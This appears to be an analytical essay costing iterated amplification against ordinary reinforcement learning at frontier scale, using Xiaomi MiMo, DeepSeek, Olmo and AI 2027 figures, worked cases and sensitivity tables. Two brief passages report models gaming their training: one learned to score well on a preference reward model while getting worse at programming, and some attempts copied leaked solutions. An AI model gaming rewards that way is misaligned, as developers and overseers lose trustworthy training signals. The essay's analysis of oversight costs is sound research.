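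Other runs show that the compute per step depends heavily on the setup. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) reports that one reinforcement-learning step on DeepSeek-V3.2 used 512 AI chips for about 50 minutes, or 427 chip-hours. R1-Zero averaged about 10 GPU-hours per step. The chips and tasks differ, but the number of steps is a poor measure of total compute unless one knows what each step involves.

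The developer also pays for rollouts that teach the model nothing. If all 16 attempts at a task succeed, or all fail, none is better than the average and there is nothing to reinforce. For a task that the model solves with probability $p$, this happens with probability

$$p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}.$$

When the model solves a task 50% of the time, the attempts in a group almost never all get the same reward. At 90%, this happens in 19% of groups, and at 99% in 85%, so the developer has to generate nearly seven groups on average to get a useful one. Tasks that the model solves only 1% of the time also take nearly seven groups. Xiaomi discards the groups that aren't useful and keeps generating until it has a full batch of useful ones.

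According to Xiaomi, writing the rollouts took 43.8% of the Pro run's cost, updating the model 43.5% and grading 12.7%. Under the FLOP rule, updating should cost three times as much as writing, so writing was about three times as expensive, relative to updating, as the rule implies. In the earlier Kimi K2 workload, that factor was 26. Xiaomi kept its chips busier by running generation and training at the same time and by interrupting long rollouts and resuming them in the next step.

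The grading share is high because passing tests doesn't distinguish a careful solution from a sloppy one. For many coding tasks, Xiaomi gave all 16 attempts to a grader model that could read the code, run further tests and rank the successful attempts by quality. The grader also set the reward to zero when it confirmed that an attempt had copied a leaked solution.

The grader seems to have saved compute elsewhere. In a smaller test without it, rollouts quickly grew longer until many hit the length limit, and the success rate stopped improving. With the grader, rollouts grew longer only gradually, and the success rate was still rising at step 52.

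### Reinforcement learning's share of the total

Disclosed figures show that post-training compute has risen steeply from a very low level. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining and 5,000 for post-training. R1 started from the same pretrained model and used about 30 times as many GPU-hours for post-training.

| Model | Pretraining | Post-training | Ratio |
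|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,664,000 GPU-hours | 5,000 GPU-hours | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | the same | 147,000 GPU-hours | 5.5% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (2025) | about 1.4 million GPU-hours | about 134,000 GPU-hours | 10% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash (2026) | about \$7 million (estimate) | \$0.9 million | 13% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (2026) | about \$12 million (estimate) | \$2.6 million | 21% |

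The last three rows need some explanation. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a fully open model, gives a training cost of \$2.75 million at \$2 per GPU-hour, which is 1.4 million GPU-hours. That total includes some post-training, so the true ratio is a little higher. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reinforcement learning for version 3.1 ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs. The pretraining costs for Xiaomi's models assume that Xiaomi paid as much per FLOP as DeepSeek did for V3. If newer chips halved that price, the Pro model's ratio would be over 40%.

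DeepSeek's post-training budget for V3.2 was more than 10% of the pretraining cost. Less information is available for closed models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) mention in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that reinforcement-learning compute increased more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, with a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

The ratio also depends on whether one counts GPU-hours or FLOP. If every R1-Zero rollout had reached the length limit, the run would have processed $2.1 \times 10^{11}$ tokens. With 37 billion active parameters and 10 FLOP per parameter per token (including the reference copy of the model), that is $7.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or 2.4% of the $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ used in pretraining. Most rollouts were much shorter, so the true FLOP share was probably well under 1%, whereas the share in GPU-hours was 3.8%. GPU-hours are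 the fairer measure of cost, since a chip costs as much while waiting for memory as while multiplying. Amplification should also be measured in GPU-hours, because its calls have the same inefficiency.

Published totals usually leave out the trial runs. For one supervised stage, the Olmo developers did four runs in parallel with different learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, and kept the best. The four runs used about 37,000 GPU-hours in total, of which the one they kept used about 9,000. They say the theory of post-training is less developed than that of pretraining, so they have to find good settings by experiment for each new base model.

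### How much a model learns per FLOP

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord argues that the move from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. If he is right that reinforcement learning is a poor use of compute, the baseline will need more compute as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, and amplification will look better by comparison.

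In pretraining, every token of text tells the model something, because it can compare its prediction with the word that really came next. A task marked only as passed or failed tells it nothing until the end, and then very little. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is at most 1 bit, when $p$ is 50%, and about 0.08 bits when $p$ is 1%. A rollout of 1,000 tokens therefore gives at most a thousandth of a bit per token, and a rollout of a million tokens at most a millionth. The longer the job, the worse the rate. Xiaomi's coding tasks, with about 130,000 tokens each, fall in the upper half of Ord's range (on a logarithmic scale).

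The arithmetic is right, but a bit about whether a proof works may be far more useful than a bit about which synonym an author chose. R1-Zero's 5.3 million training rollouts, each marked right or wrong, carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. Training on them raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Presumably the model already had most of the knowledge from pretraining, and the rewards taught it to use that knowledge. The Thinking Machines experiment also suggests that bits from rewards can be more useful, since plain imitation had no clear advantage in compute over reinforcement learning there.

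Developers can also get more than one bit from a rollout by grading it in more detail, but the gain is limited. Sixteen pass-or-fail marks carry at most 16 bits, and a complete ranking of 16 attempts carries at most about 44, less than three times as many. Distillation avoids this limit, but someone has to train the teacher model first.

Ord's second argument, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses benchmark scores of OpenAI's reasoning models rather than counting bits. He finds that it typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference, so a tenfold increase in inference helps as much as a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning. By his earlier estimate, the step from one GPT generation to the next gives the same boost as about 1,000 times the inference. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning would have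 to grow by a factor of about $1{,}000^2$, or a million, to give a similar boost. The increases so far were feasible only because developers started with so little reinforcement learning.

In a February 2026 reply, Epoch AI calls the framing useful but points out that the data on reinforcement learning are limited. The cost of reaching a given level of capability also falls fast, so the long outputs Ord worries about may not stay expensive.

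Khatri and colleagues had published more systematic data in October 2025, from experiments that used over 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained models mostly on mathematics problems and fitted the success rate $R$ on similar problems, held back from training, to

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ the initial success rate, $A_{\max}$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute that gives half the possible gain, and $B$ the steepness of the curve. They fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and it correctly predicted the next 50,000.

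With $B = 2$, close to what they found for their preferred recipe in one comparison, the model has half the possible gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 90% at three times that compute and 99% at ten times. Another hundredfold increase would add less than one percentage point. The same proportional increase in reinforcement learning compute therefore yields a large gain in the steep middle of the curve and almost none near the top, so Ord's factor of 10,000 can only be an average over part of the curve.

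Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling by using larger batches and by allowing rollouts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, though the longer rollouts slowed progress at first. A larger model had a much higher ceiling, and it needed only a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute used by an 8-billion-parameter model to surpass that model's final performance. So more pretraining makes reinforcement learning more productive, and a developer who has reached the ceiling should improve the model or the tasks before running more steps.

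Xiaomi's results give some support to both sides. Over the run, the Pro model's score on DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6 and Flash's rose from 48.7 to 65.7, though the tasks were long enough that, by Ord's first argument, the models should have learned almost nothing. But the gains generally came with longer outputs, as Ord would expect, and a single run of each model isn't enough to tell how much of the improvement came from better use of the same number of tokens.

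Amplification may not avoid this problem. The approval-based version also reduces a long attempt to a score. The imitation-based version gets a richer signal, but that signal has to make up for using much more compute per token.

### What the baseline already shares with amplification

In his 2017 comparison, Christiano assumed that ordinary reinforcement learning needed almost no compute or time to get its rewards. Developers now spend most of reinforcement learning running their models, use other models to judge the results, and then distil the gains. Amplification involves all of these steps, so a developer who adopts it shouldn't count them as extra.

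DeepSeek's procedure for R1 includes a step much like an amplification round. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, the model wrote many answers. DeepSeek kept the good ones and trained the original pretrained model on them before a second stage of reinforcement learning. If a developer generates 16 answers for each one it keeps, the amplification factor is 16, compared with 11 in the twelve-round example. However, all 16 calls attempt the same question, whereas an amplification team divides the question up. Creating the data for supervised training took only 5,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours.

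Xiaomi went further and trained several specialised teachers, then combined their skills in one model by on-policy distillation. Its grader is also close to the overseer in approval-based amplification, because it is a version of the model itself that judges better by using tools and comparing 16 attempts than it could from one attempt alone. Grading took 29% as much compute as writing the rollouts. In Christiano's formula, that is $\varepsilon A = 0.29$, almost three times the 10% he hoped for. Xiaomi evidently thought the grading was worth the compute.

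Amplification adds question splitting, calls to answer the subquestions, training on those subquestions, and repetition over many rounds. The extra cost can be modest if a developer changes only the judge. If Xiaomi replaced its grader with a team ten times as expensive and changed nothing else, grading would rise from 12.7% to 127% of the original reinforcement-learning budget, slightly more than doubling that budget. Since reinforcement learning costs 21% as much as pretraining, the change would add about 20% to the combined cost of the two. If Xiaomi kept the ordinary grader and had the team also judge one group in ten, the change would add about 2%.

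That calculation assumes that the baseline can do the job at all. The baseline's rewards are most reliable when a program can check the answer. When DeepSeek used rewards from a model trained to predict people's preferences, the model it was training learned to score well while getting worse at programming problems, so DeepSeek used those rewards in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the second stage. For work that is hard to check, such as scientific research, Xiaomi trained teacher models on synthetic demonstrations instead. On a question like the choice between two transit plans, more reinforcement learning may not produce a better answer, however much compute it uses. A percentage overhead would then compare the resources used to train two models with different abilities.

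## A worked comparison at frontier scale

There seems to be no published estimate of the FLOP needed for amplification at frontier scale that includes the calculations. The four cases here are original calculations using the earlier formulas with assumed values, and the results are only as accurate as those values.

### The assumptions

The baseline uses $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI warns that this estimate rests largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Suppose pretraining takes 80% of the total and reinforcement learning 20%, so $P = 4 \times 10^{26}$ and $R = 10^{26}$. Amplification starts from the pretrained model, which has 100 billion active parameters. Generating a token then takes $2 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP, and training on one takes $6 \times 10^{11}$.

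That parameter count is a convenient round number, but it fits the baseline badly because a model of that size would have to train on about 670 trillion tokens to use $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. That is over 20 times as many tokens as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was trained on. A real run at this scale would probably use a larger model, so every call would require more compute.

To turn FLOP into time, suppose the developer has 200,000 H100 GPUs. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, gives this as the size of xAI's cluster. Each GPU has a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, so their combined peak is $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP per second.

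Clusters run well below their peak speed in practice. Dean assumes 35% of peak for pretraining, 20% for post-training and 10% for serving a model to users. Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. At 35% of peak for training and 10% for generation, the cluster does $7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP per second when it trains and $2 \times 10^{19}$ when it generates. Reinforcement learning, which does a quarter of its arithmetic during generation, then averages about 22% of peak, close to Dean's 20% for post-training.

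At these speeds, pretraining takes 66 days and reinforcement learning takes 27, for a total of 93. The cluster does one job at a time, so any increase in elapsed time also increases chip-hours.

In every case, the overhead is what amplification adds if the developer keeps all the ordinary reinforcement learning. If the amplification rounds replaced that stage completely, the overhead would be 20 percentage points lower.

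### Case 1: sparse oversight

In this case the developer runs ordinary reinforcement learning and has an amplified team judge 0.01% of the rollouts. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, $10^{26}$ FLOP is enough for $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ tokens. If the average rollout is 125,000 tokens, about as long as Xiaomi's, that is a billion rollouts, and the team judges 100,000 of them.

If a judgement takes 1,000 times as much compute as generating a rollout and updating the model on it, oversight adds $10^{25}$ FLOP, which is 10% of the reinforcement-learning stage and 2% of the baseline. If it takes 1,000 times as much compute as generating the rollout alone, oversight adds $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or 0.5% of the baseline.

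The larger amount takes about six days at generation speed. Waiting for judgements could delay training more. If a judgement takes 1,000 calls, each as long as a rollout, and the calls run one after another at 100 tokens per second, the judgement takes two weeks. Arranging the calls in ten successive stages, with the calls in each stage running in parallel, cuts this to 3.5 hours, but waiting that long at each of 1,000 updates would still add 145 days to the run. The developer therefore has to keep training in the meantime and apply each correction to a model that has since changed.

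### Case 2: imitation on 10 million questions per round

Each round has 10 million questions with 1,000-token answers, so the model trains on $10^{10}$ tokens. With $A = 1{,}000$, generating the answers takes

$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 10^3 \times 10^{10} = 2 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Two training passes take $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, less than 1% of that. Ten rounds take about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, or 4% of the baseline.

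A round takes 28 hours of generation and three minutes of training, so ten rounds take just under 12 days. That is 12% of the baseline's time, three times the share of FLOP, because under these assumptions each FLOP takes 3.5 times as long in generation as in training. In the Kimi K2 workload that factor was 26, which would make the ten rounds take 86 days, almost as long as the baseline.

If the ten rounds replaced reinforcement learning, the overhead would be −16%. There is no experimental evidence that imitating 100 million answers can teach a frontier model everything that reinforcement learning does, so 4% is the safer figure.

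### Case 3: imitation on a billion questions per round

With a hundred times as many questions, a round takes $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Ten rounds take $2 \times 10^{27}$, or four times the baseline.

Each round now takes 116 days, and all ten take 3.2 years, far beyond Epoch AI's limit of about nine months. The developer would need more than four clusters of this size to finish within that limit.

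Newer chips would help amplification more than the baseline, since they have improved faster at generating tokens than at arithmetic. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes an Epoch AI index of how much AI-agent work a chip can serve. In Epoch AI's model, one NVIDIA GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, though the difference in peak arithmetic is much smaller. In a test with the Kimi K3 model, the GB300 delivered about half the modelled throughput. If the GB300 generated even four times as fast as the H100s assumed here, ten rounds would take about 290 days, but they would still use four times the baseline's FLOP.

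The index assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens of stored context and adds about 1,000 new ones. That would fit a planner reading a stack of reports but not a helper answering a short subquestion.

### Case 4: a new model every round

In cases 2 and 3, the developer keeps training the same model. Suppose the developer instead pretrains a new model for each round, then trains it on the team's answers as in case 2. Ten extra pretraining runs take $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, eight times the baseline, and the answers add another 4%. The work takes about 1.8 years.

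With Christiano's geometric saving, each model needs only a fixed fraction of its successor's pretraining compute. If that fraction is 20%, the ten earlier models together add only $10^{26}$ FLOP, or 20% of the baseline. But the first model would then get only $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, about a seven-thousandth of what GPT-3 used, and the early teams would be far too weak to compare transit plans. If the fraction is 50%, the first model gets roughly as much compute as GPT-3, and the earlier models add 80% of the baseline.

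The developer could also shorten the runs as training methods improve. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) studies this for AI systems that improve their own algorithms. In its toy model, retraining from scratch makes self-improvement take about three times as long if a run initially takes 100 days, and twice as long if it takes 30. If developers have already been shortening their runs as progress speeds up, Forethought estimates a delay of about 20%.

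If algorithms become three times more efficient each year and the developer uses the whole gain to finish sooner, the ten pretraining runs take about one year. The better algorithms then make the later models no more capable, although they do improve competitors' models.

| Case | Extra FLOP | Share of baseline FLOP | Extra time | Share of baseline time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sparse oversight | $10^{25}$ | 2% | 6 days | 6% |
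| 2. 10 million questions per round | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | 4% | 12 days | 12% |
| 3. A billion questions per round | $2 \times 10^{27}$ | 400% | 3.2 years | 1,240% |
| 4. New full-size model every round | $4 \times 10^{27}$ | 804% | 1.8 years | 720% |
| 4. Each model half its successor | up to $4.2 \times 10^{26}$ | 84% | 78 days | 84% |
| 4. Each model a fifth of its successor | up to $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ | 24% | 28 days | 30% |

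### Changing one input at a time

The next table starts from case 2, which uses 4% of the baseline compute, and changes one input at a time. Most of the inputs are multiplied together, so the same percentage error in any of them has the same effect on the total. The inputs that matter most are therefore the ones whose assumed values could be furthest off.

| Input | Case 2 value | With a favourable value | With an unfavourable value |
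|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per round | 10 million | 1 million: 0.4% | 1 billion: 400% |
| Amplification factor $A$ | 1,000 | 10: 0.06% | 10,000: 40% |
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 40 billion: 1.6% | 2 trillion: 80% |
| Rounds | 10 | 3: 1.2% | 30: 12% |
| Share of the team's gain kept | 10% | 50%: 0.8% | 5%: 8% |

The number of questions matters most because nobody knows it to within a factor of 1,000. The 2018 toy tasks had an unlimited supply of questions, and their answers were a few symbols long. For a frontier model, a developer could train on 1 million, 3 million and 10 million questions and plot the scores on held-out questions. If the curve is still rising steeply at 10 million, case 3 becomes a real possibility.

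Longer answers have the same effect as more questions. If the answers and the team's calls average 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000, case 2 uses compute equal to 40% of the baseline. Distillation could shorten these outputs over time. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learned from a teacher twice its size and soon picked up its more concise reasoning. After the initial stage, each training step took less time than in ordinary reinforcement learning, even though running the teacher added a little computation. If the team's models wrote less, every later round would use less compute.

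The range for $A$ is nearly as wide, though the measured teams had values between 10 and 60. Small teams are worse than the table suggests, because they also gain less per round. At the exchange rate of 0.7, a team with $A = 10$ needs 30 rounds to match ten rounds with $A = 1{,}000$. Those 30 rounds still use only 0.2% of the baseline compute, a twentieth of what case 2 uses. The comparison assumes that distillation keeps the same share of a small gain as of a large one, which should be tested before choosing a team.

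At the other end, a team with $A = 10{,}000$ may add very little. *InftyThink+* (2026) tested a model that reasoned in rounds, each starting from the model's own summary of the previous one. The first few rounds gave most of the improvement in accuracy on competition mathematics. Before reinforcement learning, the model soon stopped improving, but after the training it improved for more rounds, though by less each time. So a developer may have to train a model to use a large team before such a team is worth paying for. Running teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 calls on the same difficult questions would show where the gains stop.

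Model size is uncertain over a wide range because developers rarely disclose it. Xiaomi's Pro model has 42 billion active parameters. Dean guesses 200 billion for GPT-4o and the equivalent of 2 trillion for Orion, a larger OpenAI model from 2024. This uncertainty affects only outsiders, since a developer knows the size of its own model.

The smaller the share of the gain the model keeps in each round, the more rounds it needs, and so the more compute and time. Suppose the goal is an improvement equivalent to a hundredfold increase in pretraining. A team with $A = 1{,}000$ has an advantage of 2.1 orders of magnitude. If the model keeps 10% of that advantage per round, ten rounds are just enough. At 50% it needs two rounds, and at 5% it needs 20. A developer can measure this share after one round by comparing the team, the old model and the new model on held-out questions, but needs at least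 three rounds to see whether the share is falling.

Several moderate errors can multiply into a large one. If the guesses for the number of questions, $A$ and model size were each too low by a factor of three, the compute needed would be 27 times the estimate, or 108% of the baseline instead of 4%.

### The break-even token budget

It may be easier to start from an acceptable overhead and ask what it buys. An overhead of 20% is $10^{26}$ FLOP, which pays for

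$$\frac{0.2\,(P+R)}{2N} = \frac{10^{26}}{2 \times 10^{11}} = 5 \times 10^{14}$$

generated tokens, where $N$ is the number of active parameters. These 500 trillion tokens have to cover every call by every team in every round.

With $A = 1{,}000$ and 1,000-token answers, the compute budget is enough for 500 million answers, or 50 million in each of ten rounds. With $A = 11$, it would be enough for 45 billion answers if training used no compute. But with such a small team, two training passes use more than a third of the compute, which reduces the total to about 29 billion answers.

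The figure of 500 trillion depends on the doubtful assumption of 100 billion parameters, but there is a version that doesn't. Pretraining uses $P/(6N)$ tokens, so the ratio of the budget to the pretraining text is

$$\frac{0.2\,(P+R)/(2N)}{P/(6N)} = 0.6 \times \frac{P+R}{P} = 0.75.$$

At 20% overhead, the teams can generate three-quarters as many tokens as the model was pretrained on, regardless of its size, which cancels out. For a model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, that is about 22 trillion. With $A = 1{,}000$, those tokens are enough for only 22 million answers in total, or just over two rounds of case 2.

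The token budget is also smaller if the developer pays for chip-hours. A fifth of the baseline's 93 days is 18.6 days, in which the cluster generates about $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ tokens, a third of what the FLOP budget allows. If amplification replaced reinforcement learning, however, the full $5 \times 10^{14}$ tokens would require no extra FLOP, and 20% overhead would allow twice as many.

### Why equal compute can still mean unequal models

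None of the cases shows that the amplified model would be at least as good as the baseline. OpenAI has published figures for how well its base models predict held-out text after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that these figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Apart from the effect of GPT-4.5's larger size, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Ord worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. If thezvi's reading is right, models can predict text about equally well after pretraining and still differ enormously in what they can do once training is complete.

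A fair test would give both methods the same pretrained model and the same additional compute, then compare the results on new questions. It would have to include questions that no program can check, since those are the reason to use amplification. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) makes a similar but simpler comparison, between distilling a teacher's reasoning and ordinary instruction training, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. It counts the FLOP for both training and use. It also notes that reinforcement learning on models of this size typically does worse than distillation and takes much more compute, but that could be different at the frontier.

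The comparison also changes if it includes the compute for using the finished model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* adds this to the total as the number of user questions multiplied by the model's size and the length of its answers. In case 2, the teams make 100 billion calls to answer 100 million training questions. If the distilled model then answers as well as a team, each user's question takes one call instead of 1,000, and after about 100 million user questions the calls saved equal the calls the teams made in training. A popular product would reach that number quickly. But AlphaGo Zero's network never learned to play as well as its search, so the actual saving may be smaller.

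Like Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, the four cases leave out failed runs and experiments.

### Errors that spoil an estimate

Each of these mistakes can change the result for case 2 beyond recognition:

- Someone who prices a full ten-way tree of depth 12 for every question gets $2.2 \times 10^{33}$ FLOP per round, about a billion times too much. The team runs only one level.
- Both methods start from the same pretrained model. Adding its $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to the amplification side alone turns an overhead of 4% into 84%.
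- Counting the distillation step but not the team's calls gives a total of $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for ten rounds, nearly 170 times too little.
- A developer who assumes that every round gains as much as the first expects a hundredfold improvement after ten rounds. If each round gains 10% less than the one before, it takes 29 rounds and costs 12% of the baseline. If each gains 20% less, the total never gets past an elevenfold improvement.
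- A team whose 1,000 calls run in two parallel stages could finish in 20 seconds, but a cluster with 10 million such teams to run needs 28 hours. Ten times as many chips would reduce that to 2.8 hours without reducing the number of chip-hours the developer pays for.

### AI 2027's version of amplification

AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is probably the best-known scenario in which a developer trains a frontier model by iterated amplification. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses "iterated distillation and amplification" in March 2027 to help train Agent-3, which becomes a superhuman programmer.

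OpenBrain amplifies a model by letting it think for longer, use tools, consult other AIs or run as many parallel copies. It then keeps only the best results and distils them with reinforcement learning. No person chooses the subquestions, and the model need not split the question at all, so this is closer to what developers already do than to Christiano's proposal. The scenario acknowledges that such methods had long worked mainly on tasks with checkable answers. It assumes that by 2027 the models can judge less clear-cut work well enough to extend the method to many other tasks. A developer who wanted to train on transit plans would need that ability, and the scenario gives no evidence for when it will arrive.

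In the story, OpenBrain has too little hardware to use large teams often. AI 2027 says amplification can use "orders of magnitude more compute", but only three datacentres generate training data while two update the model. If all five are the same size, generation gets 1.5 times as many chips as training. At the speeds assumed here, ordinary reinforcement learning would already need a ratio of about 1.2. With two training passes, a ratio of 1.5 allows an average $A$ of only 2.6. OpenBrain could use teams with $A = 1{,}000$ for only about one training answer in 600.

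### The compute forecast behind the scenario

Dean's supplement estimates how a leading company would divide its compute, though he calls this part exploratory and a best guess. Generating synthetic data takes 20% of the compute from 2024 to 2026, then 27% in the first quarter of 2027 and 22% to 23% for the rest of that year. Training runs take 40% until 2026, then fall from 30% to 20% over 2027. By the middle of 2027, the company uses about as much compute to generate data as to train models.

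In the forecast, Agent-2 takes $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP to train, and Agent-3 adds another $10^{28}$. Generating data over the same months takes about $10^{28}$ more. If all of that data went into Agent-3, the new stage would use about as much compute as Agent-2's entire training, an overhead of roughly 100%. Dean does not list amplification separately, so its share of this compute could be anywhere from small to nearly all.

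The forecast includes enough compute for something like case 2. In the second quarter of 2027, data generation gets 23% of $2.5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, or $5.8 \times 10^{27}$. Dean assumes a model with 10 trillion parameters, 100 times as many as in case 2, so each round of 10 million questions takes $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The quarter's compute is enough for about 29 rounds, or about ten if the chips generate at 10% of their peak speed instead of the 30% Dean assumes overall. The forecast does not include enough compute for case 3, because one round would use three-quarters of the whole year's compute for generating data.

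Dean also guesses at what OpenAI did in 2024, and this is closer to a real estimate of amplified data. He supposes that GPT-4o generated 500 trillion tokens and that search and grading kept about one in 16, or 30 trillion. Orion generated another 5 trillion that needed no filtering. By the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes $2.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, close to his figure of $2.5 \times 10^{26}$. (His own table implies twice that, since 20% of the company's compute for the year is $5 \times 10^{26}$.)

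The filtering gives an $A$ of about 16, near the low end of the measured teams, although the extra calls produce rejected drafts rather than answers to subquestions. The total of 505 trillion tokens happens to be almost the same as the break-even budget, but it takes more than twice as much compute because both models are larger than the one assumed here. If the guess is roughly right, OpenAI was already generating data in 2024 on the scale that amplification would need.

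The 2027 figures are uncertain. The forecast expected a run of $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP to finish by February 2026, eight times the estimate for Grok 4, though nobody outside the companies knows how much compute the newest closed models used. The forecasters have also moved their median date for a superhuman programmer back by a year and a half since they published the scenario.

### A small company's attempt

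The company Deep Cogito says it has already trained language models this way. Its *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) announces four models with 70 billion to 671 billion parameters. The company started from existing open models, let each one reason at length, then trained it to anticipate where the reasoning would lead. For the largest model, it also gave feedback on the reasoning itself, to discourage wandering. Deep Cogito reports that this model matches DeepSeek's latest reasoning model with 60% shorter reasoning, but falls short of o3 and Claude 4 Opus.

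The company says it spent under \$3.5 million on all eight of its models, including data generation and over a thousand experiments. At \$2 per GPU-hour, that buys at most 1.75 million hours. On H100s running at 20% of their peak, that is about $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or 0.25% of the baseline. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining alone cost about \$5.3 million at the same hourly rate.

So a form of amplification can be very cheap for a developer who starts from someone else's pretrained model. These are the company's own claims, and it says it has so far used less compute than post-training usually takes. The announcement doesn't give the number of rounds, the number of questions or the value of $A$, so it does little to narrow the ranges in the sensitivity table.
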